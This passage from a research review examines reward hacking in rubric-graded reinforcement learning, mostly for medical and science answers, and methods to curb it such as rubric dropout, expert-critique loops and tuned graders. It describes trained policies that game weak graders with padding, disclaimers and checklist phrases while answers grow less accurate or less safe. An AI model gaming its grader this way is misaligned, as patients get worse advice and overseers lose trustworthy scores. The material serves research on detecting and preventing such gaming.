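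The panel of models usually chose the trained policy when it had the rubric and the original policy when it did not. Both ways of judging produced a majority winner on 432 questions. Of these, the trained policy won 373 with the rubric, and the original won 355 without it. (The paper's text gives these shares as 85.8% and 78.4%, slightly different from what its table of counts implies.) On 304 of the 432 questions, or 70%, the verdict changed from the trained policy to the original without the rubric.

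| Average rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the model's score on the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5% of available points, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also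 grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of the medical rubrics from the same dataset. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Of its sixteen criteria, one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires each of two medical names for the condition to appear at least twice, and a third requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". A fourth calls for a brief, direct answer. A policy that maximizes its score on this rubric will not write what a worried parent wants to read.

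Li and colleagues tried adding criteria that subtract points for mistakes. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with these penalties scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 without them, so they left the penalties out. They attribute the lower score to the graders, which applied these criteria inaccurately. The rubrics therefore omit some criteria because graders could not apply them reliably, and a stronger grader might make some of them usable.

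The verdicts of the judges without a rubric call for some caution. These judges were told to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness also went by the number of errors, so an answer three times as long would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false. This seems to be roughly what happened. As the policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to that increase. Six false claims are still worse than two for someone asking for medical advice, but part of the drop in "factual correctness" reflects the answers' extra length, which the drop in brevity already counts.

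Grader quality mattered here too. In medicine, with GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak grader and 0.31 under the strong one, but even with the strong grader the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons. When the medical policy answered HealthBench questions, its overall rating fell by 0.24, and judgements with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of the questions that had a clear winner, compared with 27.8% before. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, which fits the explanation that the original rubrics left too much out. However, the questions also differed, and the answers grew less.

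### Missing criteria, or criteria that cancel out

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger drop with a newer model and disputes part of this explanation. Training Qwen3-4B on the same dataset's medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers.

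The paper attributes much of the failure to adding up points, because a sum lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easier material. In an extension of the invented warfarin rubric, an answer that recommends ibuprofen but also warns about bleeding, suggests paracetamol, mentions a pharmacist and lists the signs of bleeding scores 25/25. A short answer that advises against ibuprofen, warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol scores 15/25. If the rubric adds a 10-point penalty for recommending ibuprofen, both answers score 25/35 under the formula used in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, because the short one earns 15 points for its content and 10 for avoiding the penalty. The reward therefore doesn't favor the safe answer, even though the rubric includes the right criterion.

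A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases found the same kind of incentive in the real rubrics. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

In training, the experimenters kept the wording of every criterion but sorted the criteria into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria then ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovered about a third of the loss. When the grader instead read the whole list and gave a single score, the result was 36.7. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but the score still ended at 27.1, so long answers were more a result of the problem than its cause.

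That still leaves about two thirds of the loss, some of which may come from missing criteria. The paper's own method also adds a sentence to each group describing what would void it, such as delaying urgent care. This added about two points, a small gain given the variation between runs. Grader error probably contributed too. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed an answer on one of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same model family as the training grader passed it nearly half the time after training, up from about a quarter before. None of the rubric-trained policies got back to the untrained model's 54.1.

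### What a better grader cannot supply

A developer can fix misapplied criteria with a stronger grader and can change how the points add up without consulting anybody. A missing criterion is harder to fix because somebody has to know that it belongs in the rubric. Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question rewards the correct dose, taking the tablets with food and stopping after a few days, but doesn't mention blood thinners. A grader that applied this rubric perfectly would give full marks to the dangerous answer, and so would every member of a panel using the same rubric.

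Catching a grader's failure doesn't always require a physician. The panel models noticed padding and loss of focus as soon as they judged without the rubric. But the experimenters had told them to look for those qualities, and any attentive reader can see padding. An attentive reader can still miss a drug interaction that an answer overlooks, and asking more models for criteria may not reveal it. Li and colleagues pooled suggestions from several models, then added criteria by studying two of the highest-scoring answers. If all of those models overlook a danger, this method will not add it to the rubric.

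*ConRub-Med* (2026) uses a stricter filter for medical questions, keeping a criterion only if three different models independently proposed an equivalent one. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced which rubric, rated the results as more clinically relevant than a single model's criteria. The filter is good at removing odd or irrelevant demands, but it also removes a criterion about an interaction with warfarin if only one of the three models proposes it. A small amount of a physician's time should help most here, because a single added criterion changes the score of every answer to that question.

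### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rates are reliable only if the panel's verdicts are correct, and the panel consists of models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts on answers to 100 medical and 100 science questions, with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, which calculates one score out of 100 for passes and another for fails, each accounting for both wrong and missed verdicts, and averages the two.

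| Agreement with human experts (macro-F1) | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The paper describes the panel's agreement as similar to that between human raters. But the strong grader did as well as the panel, and the weak grader was only about four points behind it in medicine. Such a small gap is hard to reconcile with a panel that unanimously rejected up to 65% of the weak grader's new credits.

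The most likely explanation is that the answers were different. The experts had marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so its mistakes had not shaped those answers. No human expert marked the trained policies' answers, so the comparison cannot confirm that the panel judged them correctly. The panel's three models agreed with one another's majority verdicts on 95–97% of criteria, and may share some mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but the rates are lower bounds only if the panel seldom rejects a credit that a physician would allow.

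The second failure has even less support from human judgments. The comparison with experts covered only verdicts on individual criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask physicians whether they also preferred the original model's answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works around the lack of a true score by giving the judge known biases, so experimenters can tell when a policy starts to exploit them. This helps researchers study how the failure develops, but it doesn't show which biases a real grader has.

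### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make a flawed rubric harder to exploit without correcting it. At each training step, their method leaves out a random part of the rubric, always keeping at least three criteria, and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out. All the answers to a question at a given step face the same selection, because their advantages would otherwise reflect different tests. The selection changes at the next step. The grader reads the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra grading.

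Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose one answer leads the group average by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's is usually close to 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The model should therefore learn the single-criterion trick more slowly. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

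The medical test used three sizes of Qwen3, trained on the same rubric dataset, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the policy answered 1,000 questions from the hard portion of HealthBench, and GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. Claude stood in for the expert and cost about twenty times as much per word. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%.

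| Policy size | Criteria dropped | Best expert score | Average expert score, steps 400–600 | Criteria credited only by the weak grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| 4 billion | none | 27.9% | 23.2% | 47.1% |
| | about 30% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 45.9% |
| | about 50% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 41.2% |
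| 1.7 billion | none | 19.8% | 16.3% | 57.6% |
| | about 30% | 20.1% | 18.0% | 53.2% |
| | about 50% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 55.3% |

Dropout reduced the decline after the peak and the number of wrong credits, but it hardly raised the peak itself. A developer who could stop training there would therefore gain little from it. The difference persisted when the largest policy's training was extended to two full passes through the data. An alternative method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, had an average expert score of 27.0%, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

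The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Nearly all the results come from single runs. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only the run that trained the 4-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria dropped. The policy's average expert score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

Some of the weakness comes from repetition in the rubrics. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping whole groups. In medicine, this raised the average expert score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on policy size, and reduced wrong credits by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

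Even with whole groups of criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini marked more than a third of all criteria as met when Claude judged them unmet in grading the largest policy. Dropout also can only select from the criteria a rubric already has. When it removed 60% of them, the average expert score fell below the result without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave a rubric's defects in place and proposes repairing the rubric before training.

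## The loop of training, stopping and collecting new critiques

New expert critiques can show what a grader's rubric leaves out and cover answers that the policy has only just learned to write. Ye and Benton's May 2026 paper is the fullest test so far of a loop that collects such critiques during training. In that paper, a stronger language model stood in for the expert and produced all the expert scores and critiques.

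The loop had two versions. Rewriting the grader's instructions after each batch of critiques took very little of the expert's time but recovered at most about a third of the possible improvement. Training the grader on the critiques took more of the expert's time and recovered most or all of the possible improvement.

### Two tasks with a known ceiling

For the first task, the policy wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic. The expert's instructions required it to insist on coherence and technique, accept almost any theme, and generally mark down clichés, explicit philosophising and overwrought prose. It also had to score stories finely enough that a difference of one or two points out of 100 was meaningful.

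For the second task, the policy read a proposal for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and planned the best first experiment, again in about 1,000 words. A researcher had to be able to follow the plan exactly and finish in about a week. The expert graded the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 meant the work of a world-class one. This task resembles the warfarin question more than story writing does, because a fluent plan can contain a flaw that only a specialist would notice.

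Ye and Benton compare methods by performance gap recovered, where 0 is the untrained policy and 1 is the result of direct training. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* uses the same term, but there 0 means that a strong model ends up no better than the weak model that taught it, and 1 means that it performs as well as it can. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

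| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, and starting point for the grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Improvement from direct training on expert scores | 39 points | 18 points |
| Share recovered with the original grader | 8%, or about 3 points | 39%, or about 7 points |

The original grader in the last row had the expert's instructions but none of its critiques. It did much better on research plans than on stories, probably because Haiku is the more capable judge. Haiku and Opus 4.5 also come from the same company, so their judgements may have been similar from the start. Either way, the loop had far more room to improve the grader on stories.

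### Rewriting the grader's instructions

The form of the loop that uses fewer resources doesn't update the grader's parameters. A language model's judgements depend heavily on its prompt, so a developer can correct a grader by giving it better instructions or worked examples, which is called in-context learning. Each round has five steps.

1. The current policy writes a batch of outputs. The grader and the expert both assess them, and the expert writes a critique as well as a score.
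2. A language model compares the two sets of assessments and writes a rubric for the grader. In a variant, the grader instead gets examples of the expert's grading, chosen separately for each prompt.
3. Ye and Benton keep the new instructions under which the grader agrees best with the expert.
4. The policy trains against the grader for 50 steps.
5. Ye and Benton check the grader against the expert, and either continue training or return to the first step with the policy's latest outputs.

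On the story task, 50 training steps cover 3,200 stories. The expert assessed about 3,000 in the entire run.

The model that writes the rubric sees each story with both assessments in full, including the grader's reasoning. It is instructed to look for systematic blind spots in the grader's judgement and to work out what makes one story deserve a higher score than another. It drafts weighted criteria, refines them, and turns them into a complete grading prompt that a weak model can follow, including how to add up the points. It is also told not to give general advice about what range the scores should fall in, because only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect training.

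Suppose the grader gives a story a high score for its thoughtful closing reflection, but the expert complains that the last paragraph explains the moral. The new rubric might deduct ten points whenever a narrator states the theme outright. The grader could then apply that criterion to thousands of later stories, even though the expert had complained about only a few.

On stories, this form of the loop recovered up to about 35% of the gap, or nearly 14 points, with one-fiftieth as many expert samples as direct training. There were no further gains after the first update, even in later rounds where the grader's advantages again correlated positively with the expert's.

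One possible reason is that instructions can tell a small model what to look for without making it better at detecting it. Qwen3-8B can be told that incoherent stories deserve few points and still miss that a character who died in the second paragraph is alive at the end. If so, the first rewrite would correct the grader's priorities and later ones would have little left to fix. The experiments don't separate this explanation from others, such as the policy having already drifted into a style that was hard to recover from.

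For research plans, the original grader recovered 39% without any critiques, while using critiques recovered up to 35% with 30 times fewer samples than direct training. Ye and Benton acknowledge that the methods based on new instructions generally did no better for Haiku than the original prompt. The critiques therefore saved samples only relative to direct training, and they took expert time without improving on the original grader.

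Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade. Haiku still had plenty to learn about grading these plans, though, because training it on critiques recovered the whole gap. The comparison is uneven, since the training used about three times as many expert samples.

### Training the grader on critiques

In the form of the loop that takes more expert work, the expert first assesses a large batch of outputs from the untrained policy. The grader trains on these assessments by reading each story and learning to reproduce the expert's critique, reasoning about the score, and score, one word fragment at a time. Ye and Benton call this full-trace distillation. The policy then trains against the new grader for a set number of steps. Next, the expert assesses a smaller batch of the policy's latest outputs, and the grader trains on those assessments.

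They tried three budgets for stories and two for research plans.

| Task and budget | Expert samples at the start | Expert samples per update | Policy training steps per round | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
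| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

On stories, Ye and Benton report recovering 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. On research plans, they recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. A grader trained only on the expert's scores was much easier to over-optimise against, even with as many samples as the heavy budget allowed.

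The first batch has to be large because a little training makes the grader worse. In the story experiments, the correlation between the grader's advantages and the expert's first fell below that of the original grader, and rose well above it only with more samples and several passes through them. This is plausibly because the grader learns the expert's writing style sooner than the expert's judgement, and loses some of its own judgement in the meantime. A developer with a few hundred critiques would probably make a small grader worse by training it on them in this way. Ye and Benton estimate that the first batch needs between a thousand and ten thousand samples.

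Repetition can replace some of those samples. The ultra-light grader trained on its data nine times and the light one three times, so each processed 27,000 examples in the first round, counting repeats. This may be why a third as many critiques recovered about the same share of the gap. Repetition presumably has a limit, since a grader trained on the same critiques often enough will start to memorise them.

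Training became unstable in later rounds with both of the smaller story budgets, and Ye and Benton attribute most of the shortfall from 100% to this. They used the same reinforcement learning settings in every experiment to keep the comparison fair, and think that tuning them might have prevented the instability. The 80% may therefore understate what 7,500 critiques can teach a grader. But a developer with human experts would face the same instability and have less freedom to repeat a run that went wrong.

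It is less clear how much the repeated rounds helped on research plans, where over-optimisation was more sudden than on stories and further rounds of training the grader often did little to improve its correlation with the expert. The full recovery is good evidence that a grader can be taught from critiques, but weaker evidence that it needed fresh ones. The story experiments give better support for fresh critiques. When Ye and Benton trained new policies from scratch, the grader that learned only from the untrained policy's stories could not recover the full gap, while the graders from the next two rounds could.

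### The cost in expert hours

Ye and Benton's reported reductions in expert samples imply that direct training on stories took about 150,000 samples, somewhat more than the round figure of 100,000. With three updates after the opening batch, the heavy budget uses 50,000 expert samples, a third of the 150,000, and the ultra-light budget uses 7,500, a twentieth.

| Method, for stories | Expert samples | Hours at 10 minutes each | Gap recovered |
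|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | 3,000 | 500 | up to about 35% |
| Trained grader, ultra-light | 7,500 | 1,250 | about 80% |
| Trained grader, light | 22,500 | 3,750 | about 80% |
| Trained grader, heavy | 50,000 | 8,300 | 100% |
| Direct training on expert scores | 150,000 | 25,000 | 100% |

One person working full time would need about twelve years for the last row, seven months for the ultra-light budget and three months for the rewritten instructions. The light budget for research plans used the same batch sizes as the ultra-light budget for stories, so three updates would again take 1,250 hours.

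The two methods that use the least expert time gain similar amounts per hour. Beyond the original grader's 3 points, rewriting the instructions gains about 2.1 points per 100 expert hours, and training the grader on the ultra-light budget gains about 2.2. Training on the heavy budget gains about 0.4. A developer choosing between the first two would therefore mainly need to know how much improvement the application requires and whether 1,250 expert hours are available.

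Under every budget for stories, 40% of the expert's time goes into the first batch, before the policy starts training. Under the ultra-light budget, that batch takes 500 hours, as much as the other form of the loop needs in total, and each update then takes 250 hours. Checking the grader also takes expert time. A clean estimate of the advantage correlation needs about a thousand expert-scored outputs, which would take 167 hours, two thirds as long as an ultra-light update. On that budget, a developer would have to use the same critiques to check and teach the grader, or accept a rougher check.

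The learned grader scores every story the policy writes, so the loop doesn't reduce the total amount of grading. If all four rounds of the ultra-light run go to their full length, the policy writes 128,000 stories and the expert reads about one in seventeen. Under the heavy budget, the expert reads about one in four.

These savings are somewhat overstated because they compare each method with the full direct run, regardless of the score the method reached. The direct run could also have stopped early. If the first 80% of its improvement took half of the samples, for example, the ultra-light budget would save a factor of ten, not twenty. The correction could be larger for the rewritten instructions. If direct training reached 35% of its improvement after a tenth of the samples, it would have used 15,000 samples, only five times as many as the loop.

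Ten minutes is an assumption, and records of clinicians' time suggest it is low. The best figures come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), which logged the time 20 clinicians spent writing rubrics for an AI system that turns recorded consultations into patient notes. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote the criteria. The work took 919 hours, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. At $100 an hour, each rubric would cost about $29.50.

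Part of the time went into rubrics that failed. Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if a language model applying it consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above the least favourite, and about half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Counting the failures, rubrics took about 9.5 minutes each on average, close to the assumed ten. Discarding the failures therefore nearly doubled the expert time per usable rubric. Ye and Benton's loop doesn't require such a test for critiques, but a developer paying physicians would probably want some quality control.

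*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, planned even more physician time per case. Each case was allotted 60 minutes, with 30 for the author and 15 for each of two reviewers, or about 80 hours for 80 cases. Neither project measured how long it takes to critique a single answer, which should be quicker than comparing several notes or building a test case. At 17.7 minutes each, 7,500 critiques would take about 2,200 hours and cost about $220,000. At an hour each, they would take 7,500 hours.

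Calendar time may be a tighter limit than money. The clinicians in Shah and colleagues' project spread their 919 hours over five months, or a little over two hours a week each. At that pace, an ultra-light update of 1,500 critiques would take about six weeks at 10 minutes per critique, and more than ten weeks at 17.7 minutes. Policy training would have to pause during that time, because further training would make the critiques out of date before they arrived. A larger group of physicians would shorten the wait, but the grader would then have to learn from more people, with fewer critiques from each.

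### From a stand-in to human experts

Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one policy for each and one or two runs per method. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied significantly, but this variation was small compared with the differences between methods. The finding that trained graders outperform rewritten instructions on stories therefore seems reliable. Smaller differences, such as the one between the light and ultra-light budgets, may be partly due to chance.

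With a single stand-in expert, the grader also had only one person's preferences to learn. If 20 physicians shared the ultra-light budget, each would write 375 critiques, and the grader would have to separate what they all care about from their personal habits. Those habits might only add noise that averages out, but they could also mean the grader needs several times as much data.

On research plans, the expert and the learned grader also belonged to the same family of models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which analyses over-optimisation using ideas from the economics of regulation, is mildly reassuring on this point. In its experiments, reward models from the policy's own family gave the policy a fixed bonus, which cancels out when the algorithm computes advantages, but no additional room for exploitation. The grader's capability mattered more than its family. These results don't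 show whether Haiku learned to imitate Opus more easily than it would have a person.

No published run of the whole loop appears to have used critiques from human experts. Bai and colleagues' weekly cycle relied on crowdworkers. The closest test with scarce human experts is in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), on a task much like Ye and Benton's second one. Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans for goals taken from published papers. A frozen copy of the model from before this training graded the plans against rubrics that another model had extracted from the same papers.

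The experiment by Goel and colleagues covers the first half of the loop. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The team did not update the grader at that point. They kept the policy from step 100 and consulted human experts once, at the end, because doing so during development was too slow and expensive.

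Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the judgements, and the average score was 7.9 out of 10 for the trained model's plans, up from 7.3 for the untrained model's. So the experts confirmed that training against a cheap grader had improved the plans, provided that training stopped in time. The result doesn't show how much more the model could have improved with critiques from those experts.

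The experts' more detailed answers also lend some support to using a stronger model as a stand-in. As training went on, the training grader rated the plans as more and more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less so. The human experts' judgments matched Claude's. They found the trained model's plans more feasible in only 36% of comparisons, although they preferred them for soundness in 73%. Critiques from Claude during training would have raised a problem that the experts later identified.

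Agreement on individual goals was much weaker. A panel of three frontier models matched the human majority with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts were not very consistent with one another either. All three agreed on a winner for only 33 of the 100 goals, choosing the trained model for 31 and the original for 2. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on every goal, all three would have chosen the trained model for about 34 goals and the original for about 3. Ties may have lowered the actual counts, but the experts seem to have shared a general preference for the trained model more than a judgment about which plan was better for each goal.

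That is a problem for the loop because the learned grader needs to know which of several answers to one prompt is better. A developer could have three experts assess every output, as Goel and colleagues did, but this would triple the hours for each budget. Their comparisons also took 45 minutes each, or over 22 minutes per plan, which is more than twice the assumed time for a critique, and the plans were at most 750 words long. Goel and colleagues point out that a company training a frontier model would also need human experts for the checks during training, since it would have no stronger model to use.

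*EnGRICH* (2026) tests a different part of the procedure. It uses human-written critiques to train graders that write their own, then trains policies against those graders. It extracts reusable criteria from the human critiques and applies them to a larger dataset that records only which answer was preferred. Both the graders and the policies improved, which suggests that human critiques can teach a grader something that applies beyond the examples critiqued. But the method reuses existing critiques and does not collect new ones as the policy changes. Another limitation is that a language model, GPT-5.5, judged the quality of the graders' critiques and the policies' answers.

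Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, went further than Ye and Benton in keeping the grader up to date. Their algorithm, developed at Google DeepMind, updates both the grader and the policy in small steps as new choices between answers arrive, so there are no long rounds in which the grader can become outdated. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched conventional training on 200,000 collected in advance. The tenfold saving resembles Ye and Benton's, but the comparison is with training on a fixed dataset, not direct training on expert scores. The choices also reportedly came from a model rather than people. Continuous learning would also be hard to use with physicians who contribute two hours a week, unless training slowed down to match them.

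A developer could also use trusted scores without updating the grader. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested random audits, which penalize the policy when a trusted score shows that the grader overrated an output. Frequent audits with small penalties improved quality, while rare audits with large penalties barely did, even though the expected penalty was the same. The paper concludes that a small budget of trusted scores should be used for frequent audits with small penalties. But its comparison held the expected penalty fixed, not the number of trusted scores, and frequent audits use more scores. For a developer limited by the physician's time, the comparison would have to give both schedules the same number of audits.

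## Scores, rubrics and written critiques as material for a grader

A physician with ten minutes for an answer can score it, write a critique of it, or work on a rubric that will also apply to other answers. Physician scores on a handful of cases can bring a medium-sized model's grading close to a physician panel's, at least on a fixed set of answers. Grading is harder during training, because the policy keeps moving towards answers that the grader overrates. The most direct comparison during training, which used a stronger AI model in place of the expert, favours critiques.

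### Physician scores from a few cases

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained a grader called PrecepTron on 9,217 scores from earlier studies of medical AI, in which 11 physicians had scored 5,250 answers by clinicians and AI models. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on a single graphics card. For each rubric, they trained a separate version of the grader on a fifth of the cases, or on two cases if a task had fewer than ten, and tested it on the rest. Each task had between 2 and 46 training cases, but one case can supply many answers. For a 19-point rubric on diagnostic reasoning, two cases gave 93 scored answers.

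Adjusting all 32 billion parameters on so little data could easily lead the model to memorise the examples. Buckley and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is the frozen matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank $r$ is their shared inner dimension, set to 16, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant set to 32. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, training adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

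Most answers in these studies had high scores, so a grader could do well in training by scoring everything highly. To discourage this, the team used balanced resampling. They grouped the training answers by whether they scored in the bottom, middle or top third of the scale, then repeated answers in the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size. With 60 answers in the top third, 20 in the middle and 5 at the bottom, each middle answer would appear three times and each bottom answer five times.

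The table gives the share of answers on which each grader agreed with the physicians, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. A grader agreed if its score differed from the physicians' score by at most one point on the 0–5 scale for case conferences and emergency cases, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Task | Qwen3-32B before tuning | PrecepTron | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
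|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases, 19 points | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) |
| Management cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 71% (0.86) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 75% (0.58) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) |
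| Emergency department cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) |

Tuning raised agreement on all five tasks, and on three of them PrecepTron agreed with the physicians at least as often as the physicians agreed with one another. The frontier models, which had only the published rubrics, were inconsistent. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians more than twice as often as GPT-5 or Claude did, and averaging the three models' scores gave 44% agreement.

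PrecepTron looks less impressive when measured by kappa. All three frontier models had a higher kappa than PrecepTron on management and emergency cases, and on emergency cases tuning lowered PrecepTron's kappa from 0.68 to 0.60.

Raw agreement can also make a grader look better than it is when most scores are high. On the case conferences, the physicians' average was 88% of the maximum, or 4.4 out of 5. If the final scores were whole numbers, at least about 80% of the answers must have received a 3 or more. A grader that gave every answer a 4 would have agreed with the physicians at least about 80% of the time, more often than Claude did. That grader would be useless in training because every advantage would be zero.

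Balanced resampling is meant to prevent this kind of collapse, but it clearly helped on only one of five tasks. Averaged over three training runs per setting, it raised kappa on consultation notes from 0.51 to 0.72, while raw agreement barely changed. On the other four tasks it made little difference to kappa, and on three of them it lowered raw agreement by two to four points. It looks like an easy precaution rather than the source of PrecepTron's gains.

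Buckley and colleagues also tried to improve the untuned model's grading by changing its prompt. Adding five scored examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, which proposes and tests new prompts, was given the same training cases as the tuned grader. Its results were just as mixed, and agreement on management cases fell from 72% to 63%.

### What agreement on a fixed set leaves out

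Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron only to evaluate answers and did not train a policy against it. Its agreement with physicians is weak evidence of how it would perform as a training grader, partly because the measure counts errors that don't affect training. On the landmark cases, GPT-5's average score was 15 percentage points below the physicians'. Such an offset puts many scores outside the 10% margin, but it cancels out when the algorithm computes advantages. GPT-5 could therefore be better at ranking answers to the same case than its 30% agreement suggests. Similarly, some of PrecepTron's improvement may come from learning how generously the panel scored, which would not help train a policy. Buckley and colleagues don't report the advantage correlation, which would resolve both uncertainties.

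The answers would also change during training. One experiment by Buckley and colleagues gives a hint of how PrecepTron handles unusual answers. They gave GPT-5 only the opening words of a case and had PrecepTron score its response. On all four landmark cases not used for training, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points after seeing 50 tokens (word fragments) or fewer, roughly 40 words. In three of the four, its three possible diagnoses did not include the correct one. Much of this is due to the rubric, which rewards the form of the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, and Buckley and colleagues suggest that such rubrics may reward good guesses.

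At least one of PrecepTron's scores looks like an error. Given the first 20 tokens of a case conference about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue, GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two common heart rhythm disorders. PrecepTron gave this 5 out of 5, a score reserved for lists that contain the correct diagnosis. The actual cause was an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier procedure. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned to be lenient from the physicians.

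This example was one of four case conferences chosen because GPT-5 solved them from the fewest tokens. Selecting thin answers with unusually high scores is a good way to find a grader's mistakes, and training does this at every step.

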